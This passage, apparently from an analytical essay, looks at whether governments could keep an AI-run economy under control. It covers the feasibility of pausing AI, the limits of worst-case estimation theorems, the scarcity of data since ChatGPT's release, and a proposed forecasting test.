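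Firms could still adopt existing models during any of these waits, so the economy would keep changing even during a full pause. Effort may also move elsewhere, as computing power did when OpenAI restricted its Astra model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that a slowdown was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. By December Musk had backed Amodei's September call, according to VandeHei and Allen, although supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. The fourth premise is unproven, and Anthropic's small delays are evidence against its strongest form.

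### What "every" covers

Theorems about all estimators are narrower than the claim that an AI-run economy outruns every learning loop. Many, like Cheung and colleagues' bound, are worst-case results, and an actual economy may be easier to track. The error floor for a random walk applies to the average outcome, but only if the system is a random walk with the stated noise and drift.

Each theorem also fixes in advance the readings, the range of possible systems and the delay, all of which people can alter. They can measure the causes of a change, find a theory that ties several parameters together, act sooner or slow the system down. The theorems show only that a cleverer calculation from the same data at the same speed would not succeed, so they can't rule out every learning loop that people might build.

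Determining which side of a threshold an economy is on requires four quantities: the average growth of the deviation, the unpredictable variance of that growth over one loop delay, the average effect of the policy, and the uncertainty of that effect. Nobody has estimated all four for an AI-run economy, and Kulveit and colleagues also note that the right metrics and thresholds for human influence are still unknown.

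One problem is that there are too few data. Only two complete 18-month periods have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sixteen quarters have passed too, but if they gave the scatter factor of 1.3 used above, the 95% range for the variance would run from about 0.55 to 2.4 times the estimate, even assuming independent quarters and constant variance. With an 18-month delay, the greatest average growth a government could handle would then lie anywhere between 0.8-fold and 2-fold, so a fault that grew by half in that time could be above or below that limit.

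The effect of policy is even harder to estimate. Governments rarely vary a policy just to learn what it does, and people change their behaviour in response. If AI keeps rebuilding the economy, the equation that describes it may also change before anyone has estimated it.

A more modest test could cover one quantity at a time, such as wages in an occupation. Forecasters could publish dated forecasts with a lead time equal to the length of the government's loop, and compare their errors with those of a forecast that ignores all recent data. If the informed forecasts are no better, recent records have no predictive value for those forecasters at that delay, as in Lin's limit. If even one forecaster regularly does better, the limit for that quantity lies at a longer delay. But no number of failures would rule out success by someone with a better method or better data.
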